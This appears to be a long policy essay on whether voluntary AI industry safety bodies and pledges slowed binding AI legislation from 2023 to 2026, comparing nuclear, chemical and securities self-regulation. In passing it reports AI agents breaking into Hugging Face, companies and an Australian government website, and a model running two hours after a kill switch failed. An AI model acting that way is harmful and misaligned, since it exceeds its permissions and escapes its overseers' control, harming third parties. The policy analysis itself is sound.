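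Self-regulation in finance never displaced securities law, because that law created it. Congress kept adding to securities law after 1938, including through a major financial reform in 2010. The brokers' association is therefore good evidence that an industry body can help enforce binding regulation, but it provides almost no evidence on whether such a body could replace that regulation.

### What the stronger bodies had

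| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | NASD and FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Poor ratings, higher premiums, pressure on boards | Fines, suspension, lifetime bars | None announced |
| Regulator behind the body | Enforced pollution law but did not supervise the programme | NRC can close a plant | SEC approves rules and can act itself | None |
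| Exposure to another member's failure | Reputation | Reputation, shared liability, fear of closures | Levies for a fund that compensates customers of failed brokers | Reputation |
| Outside access to results | Public emissions data, but no audit of the codes | NRC and insurers, not the public | SEC inspections and public disciplinary records | Accredited auditors; publication undecided |

Penalties matter because a company can adopt a standard on paper without paying for real compliance. An AI body could refuse to accredit a developer's auditor or announce that a developer had failed a test. Anything stronger, such as a joint refusal to deal with a member, would raise antitrust problems like those that held back the chemical association. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted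 antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Without an exemption, a body may be limited to mild penalties.

Of these conditions, the planned Authority most plainly lacks a regulator behind it. The FINRA-like body that the Treasury considered in July would have reported to the SEC, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, but the three developers carried on without a regulator. Washington can still threaten them, as its temporary ban on exporting Anthropic's models showed, but a threat that depends on the president's mood gives a developer little reason to follow any particular standard. The NRC, by contrast, could close Peach Bottom for breaking rules that the plant's owner already knew.

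An accident at one AI developer can harm the others. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the whole industry faced new bills and angry voters. But a developer could also win customers from a competitor that has an accident. Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they could reveal their weaknesses to one another without losing business. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the AI companies were fierce competitors and that there was "no consensus among them" about standards. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk has proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. This resembles INPO's use of visiting engineers, except that the testers would work for the developer's competitors.

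A legislature could create more shared exposure by making every frontier developer pay part of the damage from any other's catastrophe, as reactor owners do. Such a scheme would need a statute, but it would give each developer a reason to inspect its competitors properly and insist on repairs. Thomas thinks it might work, but objects that companies would end up bargaining over safety privately, with no public scrutiny. That worry is fair, since INPO's reports are secret.

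The value of outside access depends on who has it. INPO publishes little, but the NRC and the insurers can act on what they see. Anyone could look up a chemical company's emissions in the 1990s, yet members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, because few people could both interpret the numbers and punish a company. King and Lenox conclude that "informed outsiders" may have to administer the penalties. The planned auditors would be informed, but nobody has said what would happen after a bad report.

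Three cases can't show which condition matters most, because the stronger bodies had several at once. But both had a federal regulator behind them, since INPO had the NRC, along with the Price-Anderson Act, and FINRA has the SEC. If displacing a law means removing the regulator behind the body, it also removes one of the most likely reasons the body worked. A voluntary AI body would then be weakest when developers offered it as a substitute for law.

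### How developers' pledges held up

Outside researchers have found mixed evidence that AI companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average company earned a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI did best with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17 per cent. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero on that measure.

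The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, graded seven AI developers in July 2025. Anthropic scored highest, with a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. The grades partly reflect what the Institute thinks companies should do, so they are a poorer measure of whether companies kept their commitments.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied, and it faced no penalty. Thomas also writes that OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing before release. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones.

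The most important change was Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause training, because no developer had made a clearer promise to stop. On 24 February 2026, a new policy replaced the pledge with published plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum could not hold Anthropic to its promise or make the other members match it.

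Within a year, the company delayed its next model on its own, which makes it hard to fully accept Thomas's view that competition had left it no choice.

### Pauses and withheld releases

Axios reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training. On 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed during an incident with one of OpenAI's models, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models. At the end of the month, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI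 model*.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next main model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). The company also said it had fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

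These decisions are evidence that companies sometimes accept real costs without a law. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days before the announcement, in the largest stock offering on record, and Amodei acknowledged "costly delays". A company that cared only about its share price would probably have waited for a quieter time to announce them. OpenAI gave up a planned release of its newest model when demand for such models was very high.

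The restraint also had limits. Smaller research projects at Anthropic continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models but had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Outsiders would have trouble telling exactly what the company had stopped. OpenAI acted late for a safeguard, mostly after its models had done something alarming.

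No joint body contributed to any of the known pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced their own decisions, and no report credits the Frontier Model Forum with a part in them. The White House accord can't have led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because Fladgate describes the cancelled release as one of the reasons for the meeting that produced the accord. The planned Standards Authority did not yet exist. Pressure from the administration did cause some earlier delays in the summer of 2026.

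Joint arrangements more plausibly explain the published safety frameworks. Several companies wrote theirs because of the Seoul commitments, and the Forum's guidance may have made the frameworks more alike. Companies also copied one another, as when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. King and Lenox thought that informal influences, including joint arrangements and copying, might let an industry body improve its members without penalties. In AI, these influences have produced documents and promises of access, but the decisions to stop came from inside individual companies.

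Outsiders forced some of the disclosures. Google revealed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. An industry body that relied on members to report their own incidents might not have learned of Google's before the newspaper did.

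Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that paused, cited their pauses while asking for tighter rules on the day of Anthropic's announcement, Grande (2026) reported. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, had already called the White House accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). He said that new generations of models now arrived within weeks of each other. At that speed, a competitor that had not agreed to a six-week delay could release several models during it. Anthropic has said it will wait beyond January if its security is not good enough by then, a judgment it will make itself.

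## What happened to AI legislation from 2023 to 2026

If voluntary bodies hold back binding law, bills should have slowed or lost their stricter parts after companies made joint commitments. The table lists the main voluntary schemes alongside the laws, bills and votes from the same months. A law counts as a disclosure or audit duty if the developer makes the final decision on release, and as structural reform if someone else can overrule that decision.

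| Date | Voluntary scheme | Law, bill or vote | Kind of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | White House commitments from seven companies, then eight more | Two senators propose federal licensing | Structural reform |
| October 2023 | | Biden's executive order on AI (revoked January 2025) | Disclosure |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | EU gives its AI Act final approval | Disclosure and audit, with a structural element |
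| August–September 2024 | US AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | California's legislature passes SB 1047; the governor vetoes it | Audit, with structural elements |
| February 2025 | | California legislators introduce SB 813 and AB 1405 | Audit |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | US Senate votes 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws | Neither |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53 | Disclosure |
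| December 2025 | | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Disclosure |
| May–June 2026 | CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; order on voluntary federal reviews | Great American AI Act draft; Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure and audit |
| July 2026 | | FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and audit, with an emergency power |
| July 2026 | | AI Kill Switch Act | Structural reform |
| August 2026 | Unpublished framework for the federal reviews | EU gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | As for the AI Act |
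| September 2026 | White House accord | Sanders and Casar's bill on superintelligence | Structural reform |
| November 2026 | | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act; Australia's plan | Mainly disclosure and audit |
| December 2026 | Deadlines for the accord | | |

Two American bills with structural elements reached a governor. Gavin Newsom vetoed California's, and Kathy Hochul negotiated the structural element out of New York's.

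### Washington from the first pledges to the midterms

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration, among other things, to make sure products were safe before releasing them to the public, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In its July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House called the promises a critical step and said it would also develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation.

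In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used a 1950 defence law to require developers of the largest models to report how they trained and tested them. This was the first binding federal duty on these developers, and it came three months after their first pledges to the federal government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and Congress had passed no law that would keep the requirement in force.

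Licensing proposals did worse, despite early support from senators and industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. That September, seven weeks after the first pledges, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework for such an agency. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing at a hearing on the day eight more companies signed the pledges. The idea then lost support. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer's bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap that asked committees to consider when to require testing before release, but it didn't propose licensing. A year later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

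This part of the federal record best fits the critics' case. Structural reform dropped off the agenda while the voluntary bodies were growing, and companies that had asked for it stopped doing so. But a new president had also taken office, promising to remove AI rules. Hawley and Blumenthal kept pursuing reform, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill to bar developers from deploying advanced systems without taking part in a federal testing programme, but it never came to a vote.

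Congress then debated whether states could regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate's version linked the moratorium to federal broadband money. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to agree on a shorter ban, but Blackburn withdrew her support and proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates support for AI regulation, since even Cruz voted to remove a provision he had championed, but it shows that very few senators would publicly defend blocking state laws when Congress had passed no rules to replace them.

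Trump tried again without Congress, using an executive order, which can put pressure on states but can't repeal their laws. The order, dated 11 December 2025, linked states' eligibility for broadband money to their AI laws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Presidential Executive Order on a National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that force AI models to deceive people.

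#### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The frameworks would have had to cover "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The revenue threshold and the definition closely resemble those in California's SB 53. For three years, the draft would also have displaced state laws on how companies develop AI models.

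The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The part on frontier safety became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. It sets tiers of duties based on what a system can do. Companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by licensed independent verification organisations. Companies that only use other firms' AI would have the lightest duties, according to Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

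Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful system, and impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

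Lieu and Moran were responding to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, but their bill might not have covered it. The attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents in such tests and applies to systems that companies offer to others. A law based on this text could therefore fail to cover the stage when developers first discover what a new model can do.

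#### The accord and its deadlines

The White House accord of 29 September, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is one page long and describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor also checks it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. National Law Review compares this with practice in banks and listed companies, where management is not the only judge of its own controls.

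The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the accord's text, under which auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company's only control is an alarm that sounds when a model tries to enter an outside computer system. If the alarm works, the company could pass, even if an expert would have wanted a barrier that stops the model. The accord lets the company choose its level of protection, whereas a law could set a minimum for the auditor to enforce.

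Trump then appointed the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force began work in mid-October and told laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning sounds stricter than the accord, which has no penalties.

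On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates for some of the promises. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. A longer quotation in Sputnik International adds that they would announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by the end of December, with the controls themselves to come later.

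Dates make the accord easier to check, since each company should have an auditor in January. But the statement, as quoted, does not specify when the first audit will happen or whether anyone outside will see the results. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

#### A new Congress

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more states.

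Democrats have large majorities, but not large enough to legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, that means 290 votes in the House, 31 more than Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. A strict AI law therefore needs either the president's signature or considerable Republican support.

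Trahan became more ambitious after the election. Her outline of 19 November would displace only state laws that protect people less than the FRONTIER Act does, "to create a federal floor". Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revised version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. By 26 November Trahan had not published the bill's new text.

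### What the states did

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. They also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce these duties, so a court could in some cases have overruled a developer's decision to release a model. An earlier version would have created a new state office to supervise developers, but Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed that provision after criticism from Anthropic and others.

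Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their cost and computing power rather than by how people used them. He appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The veto delayed a frontier AI law by a year, and the law that passed imposed duties to publish and report instead of the vetoed bill's limit on release.

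Two other California bills would help create a market in private assessors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers, which could then use the certificate as a defence if sued for harm. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither became law in 2025, though Gadinis's remark that California had just registered inspectors suggests the register later went ahead. A certificate that protects developers in court gives them a strong reason to seek an audit, but it also makes lenient auditors more attractive to them.

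New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments that removed the ban, sharply cut the maximum penalties and brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also covers frameworks, incident reports and audits. By June 2026, Trahan's office was listing frontier safety laws in Illinois, California and New York as laws her federal draft would take over.

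California and New York reached similar results by different routes. In both states, the legislature voted to limit the release of AI models and the governor preferred disclosure. This supports the expectation that laws will pass on terms the leading developers can accept, but it doesn't show that a safety consortium set those terms. These developers lobbied on both bills under their own names and through trade associations.

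### Europe, Britain and Australia

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. These powers are weaker than licensing because the Commission cannot require developers to get permission before release, but it can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it finds a serious risk.

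Days earlier, the EU had postponed another part of the AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Their start moved from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices that already have their own safety rules. One reason was that Europe's standards organisations had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. People from industry, including the regulated companies, do much of the drafting in these organisations.

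Many of the standards were complicated and the committees had little time, so industry did not necessarily stall them on purpose. In July 2025 more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also openly asked for a two-year pause, so ordinary lobbying may explain much of the delay. The duties on frontier models, the main concern of the safety consortia, took effect on schedule.

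Britain is a better example for the view that shared testing stalls regulation. It founded the first government AI safety institute in 2023, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, the government had not introduced a bill. The institute kept testing models by agreement with their developers, which gave ministers some of what a law was supposed to provide. But in early 2025 British newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration, a motive the institute's work would not explain.

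By contrast, Australia's government said on 10 November 2026 that it would require frontier companies to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with advice from the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman. The institute, a testing body, would support the regulator as INPO did for nuclear power, though unlike INPO it belongs to the government.

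On the same day, the government released the 18 recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had entered a government health website. It accepted all of them, including one to consider compulsory deadlines for reporting misbehaviour by AI systems. A parliamentary committee had recommended each of the six duties in October, so the plan was under discussion before the review appeared. The government has not published draft legislation or a start date, and it has not decided whether companies that report incidents promptly should get some protection from having those reports used against them.

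### Whether the schemes slowed the bills

Legislation did not slow down after the main voluntary schemes. Biden issued his order three months after the 2023 pledges. The EU gave its AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and the Great American AI Act appeared within a month. Australia announced its plan six weeks after the White House accord, and Trahan's stricter outline followed a week later.

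This test could easily miss a real effect. An accident or a sudden advance tends to produce both pledges and bills, so the two will appear close together even if pledges reduce the number of bills. The number of bills is also a poor measure of progress, because a member of Congress can introduce one with little effort. The dates rule out a large, immediate slowdown, but not a modest one.

Better evidence comes from several cases in which an official or lobbyist cited a voluntary scheme as a reason not to pass a law. In some of these cases, the argument failed.

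In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of legal requirements for the models on which companies build other AI products. The final Act nevertheless put binding duties on the developers of those models, with extra duties for the most capable models.

Opponents of SB 1047 also pointed to unfinished work on AI testing. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district is in Silicon Valley, argued that the science of testing for the risks the bill covered was still too immature for the duties it imposed. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and mentioned the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. The institute had announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic a month earlier, as the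 bill was passing its last votes. Newsom did not say that the institute made a law unnecessary, and in the same message he accepted that California might have to act without Congress. A shared testing body was therefore at most a supporting reason for the delay.

OpenAI made the argument more directly in August 2025, when it proposed that California treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Companies can withdraw from both, so the proposal would have let developers satisfy a binding law by making a voluntary commitment. California did not adopt this as a general rule. SB 53 contains a much narrower version, which lets the state accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own if they are at least roughly as strict.

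Statements about the White House accord offer support for both continued self-regulation and eventual legislation. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would "stick to a self-regulatory framework", and Trump's praise of self-policing supports that reading. Yet Trump and the executives signed a text that reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A legislator who wants compulsory audits could cite this sentence because every signatory has agreed in principle, while one who wants to wait could cite it because it sets no date. It does not support a law on release approval, because the steps it mentions are controls and audits.

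The administration's other voluntary scheme, the framework for reviewing models before release, is less useful to either side because it is secret. A legislator can't copy it into a bill or tell voters that it is good enough to make a bill unnecessary. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. Nolan (2026) reported complaints from smaller developers in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

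The differences between jurisdictions are the best evidence on whether consortia stall regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta belonged to the same consortium wherever they did business, but the EU, California and New York imposed binding duties on them, Australia planned to, and the US Congress did not. If membership were enough to stop a law, it should have done so elsewhere too. The governments differed in who led them, how their legislatures worked and how much they depended on the AI industry.

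One weakness of this comparison is that the White House accord was American, and voluntary federal testing gave Congress more reason to wait than it gave Australian lawmakers. These federal schemes may therefore have slowed Congress while the Frontier Model Forum had no effect anywhere. California's record partly answers this objection. Its legislators could also have waited for federal testing, but they legislated after a year's delay, and the state proposed stricter rules after the accord.

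Comparing jurisdictions reveals more about whether laws pass than about what they contain, where the jurisdictions look more alike. California, New York and Australia all chose frameworks, incident reports or outside evaluation over approval before release. Legislators copied company practice and one another, which may explain some of the similarity. Industry bodies helped shape that practice, so consortia more plausibly affected the content of laws than the number passed.

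### Other reasons Congress did not act

Presidential opposition came before the accord and would probably have been enough to stop a strict law. In June 2026 the White House listed the removal of "onerous regulations" and the order against varying state laws among Trump's achievements in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in February that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios was speaking about global governance, but the objection applies just as easily to a federal licensing agency.

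The accord may still have affected a president who already opposed regulation. It gave him something to offer after the attack on Hugging Face, when doing nothing would have been harder to defend. But members of Congress who disagreed with him kept writing bills, and he did not need the accord to refuse to sign them.

Disputes between committees were another obstacle. Saxena reports that, as a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it into 11 bills that cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce. By mid-September none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". These bills covered subjects such as research funding and teacher training, which no safety consortium had a reason to block. If even those bills stalled, the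 FRONTIER Act's slow progress is weak evidence about the effect of voluntary safety schemes.

The new majority may have similar trouble. Lau and colleagues write that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, can help write bills but can't bring them to a vote.

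Competition with China directly affected the debate. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that this was the argument he heard against safety rules. The day before, he had joined 106 other Democrats in asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Competition with China could explain the difference between Washington and Canberra, since Australia isn't trying to build the world's leading model. It explains California less well, because a state law on American developers could help China just as much as a federal one.

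Direct lobbying is the alternative explanation hardest to separate from the influence of the industry bodies, because the same companies lobby and belong to those bodies. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against supporters of strict AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of its main backers, and its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly. Brockman also signed the White House accord for OpenAI, according to The Tribune, though WPXI names Altman. A vote to weaken a bill doesn't show whether the legislator feared the fund, was impressed by the accord or was persuaded by neither.

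A president opposed to regulation and a Congress that struggled to pass even minor AI bills are enough to explain why there was no federal frontier AI law by December 2026. The industry's voluntary schemes could have added to the delay, but no federal bill on record had the votes to pass and then lost them because of such a scheme.

### Federal audits in exchange for limits on state law

A consortium can give developers benefits such as common tests and a better reputation, but only Congress can reliably protect them from state legislatures. Each new state law therefore gives companies a reason to want a federal one, even if they would prefer no regulation at all. That incentive underlies the bargain in the federal bills since June 2026, in which developers accept compulsory disclosure and audits while states lose some of their power to add further requirements.

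American carmakers were in a similar position in the 1960s. California had begun to limit exhaust fumes, and other states were considering their own rules. In a 1985 article, Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that the threat of many different standards led carmakers to stop opposing federal regulation and support a single federal rule. Congress gave them one, and in 1967 it barred states from setting their own standards for new cars. This was most of what the industry wanted, but Congress exempted California, which adopted stricter limits that Congress and other states later copied, so the national standard did not become permanent.

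The AI bills differ mainly in how much they would leave to the states. The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Both versions make the federal rule a ceiling, whereas Trahan's November outline would make it a minimum that states could exceed.

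If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a federal ceiling would replace New York's 72-hour deadline with the longer federal one. A federal floor would let New York keep its deadline, but a state with a 30-day limit would have to shorten it to 15. Developers would then have to meet the strictest deadline among the states where they did business, so in practice New York's could become the national standard.

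A federal ceiling on state laws could still be worth accepting for people who want safer AI. Most states have no frontier law and may never pass one, and a federal agency could afford better experts than a state office. If Congress required audits that no state requires, people in every state would benefit, in return for a limit on what a few states might do later. The three-year expiry in the June draft would also have forced Congress to reconsider. But a compromise that suits today's models would be hard to tighten if the next ones proved more dangerous, and Congress has acted much more slowly than the states.

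Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the minimum requirements in state laws into "a federal ceiling". His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts to persuade Trahan to oppose overriding state law. By November she supported a federal minimum that states could exceed. The campaign, the election and the summer's accidents could all have influenced her, but she was demanding more of developers after the accord than before it.

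The bargain covers disclosure and audits because the two sides already agree on them. Liccardo said that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing had support from both the large developers and safety advocates, and thought they could move quickly. There is no such agreement on release approval, so a quick federal law is likely to leave it out, and a broad ceiling on state rules could stop states from adding it. It is less clear whether the original FRONTIER Act would block a state's power to shut down a model, since the act's limits mention only transparency, audits and incident reports.

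The elections put more states under full Democratic control, so developers face a greater risk of many strict laws and have more reason to accept stronger federal duties in exchange for a ceiling on state rules. Democrats now have less reason to agree to one. On 9 November Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from all 50 states. Broadband Breakfast reports that he accepts that federal rules could displace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but would reject a bill that makes the federal standard a ceiling. Without a ceiling, though, the bill offers developers little protection from state laws, and Trahan may lose Obernolte and other Republicans whose votes she needs.

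## Where the comparison with national interest groups holds and fails

American farmers, doctors and carmakers have long made bargains like the one over a federal ceiling, accepting some duties in return for protection from others. They belong to national interest groups, which defend their members' share of one country's income. Critics who expect AI developers to behave the same way rely on a theory that comes mostly from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why some groups organise and others don't, and later what happens to a country as organised groups accumulate.

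### Why a few companies can organise and the public cannot

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about benefits that reach a whole group whether or not each member has paid for them. If a lobby wins a property-tax rebate, owners who gave it nothing get the rebate too, so everyone would rather that somebody else paid. Olson worked out when one member would pay anyway. If *F* is that member's share of the group's gain, *C* is the total cost and *V* is the gain to the whole group, the member profits from paying the entire cost when

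*F* > *C* / *V*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker safety rule would be worth $900 million to AI companies and that a campaign for it would cost $100 million. The ratio of cost to gain, *C*/*V*, is then one ninth, so any company that would receive more than about 11 per cent of the gain would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign itself. The weaker rule would cost the public $3 billion, and a campaign to stop it would also cost $100 million.

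| Group | Members | Total at stake | Stake per member | Would one member pay for a campaign alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal companies | 3 | $900 million | $300 million | Yes |
| Ten equal companies | 10 | $900 million | $90 million | No, but two could split the cost and each gain $40 million |
| The public | 300 million | $3 billion | $10 | No |

The public loses more than three times what the companies gain, but no individual loses enough money to justify spending even an afternoon opposing the rule. Ten companies can bargain over the cost because each notices whether the others have paid, which nobody would notice among 300 million people.

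Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008, reprinted posthumously) lists consumers, taxpayers, the poor and the unemployed as groups that share an interest but mostly lack an organisation to pursue it. Large groups that do organise usually have what Olson called selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or punish those who don't. For instance, American farm organisations deducted dues from the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives.

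Olson also expected small groups to provide less of a shared benefit than would be best for their members as a whole. For a safety consortium, one such benefit is the industry's reputation. A developer with 30 per cent of the industry's revenue pays the full cost of an extra safety test, but if the test prevents a scandal that would have hurt every developer, roughly 70 per cent of the benefit goes to its competitors. If Olson is right, a body like the Frontier Model Forum will do some useful work, but less than would be best for its members collectively. The public would want even more, since the members have little reason to count harm to outsiders.

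Olson's theory does not easily explain people who act out of conviction. WPXI reported that the group Irreplaceable modelled its campaign to halt frontier development on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. About a million people rallied for the freeze in New York in June 1982, though none could expect their own attendance to change the result. The theory is more convincing when applied to the years of committee work that follow a rally.

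### Narrow and encompassing organisations

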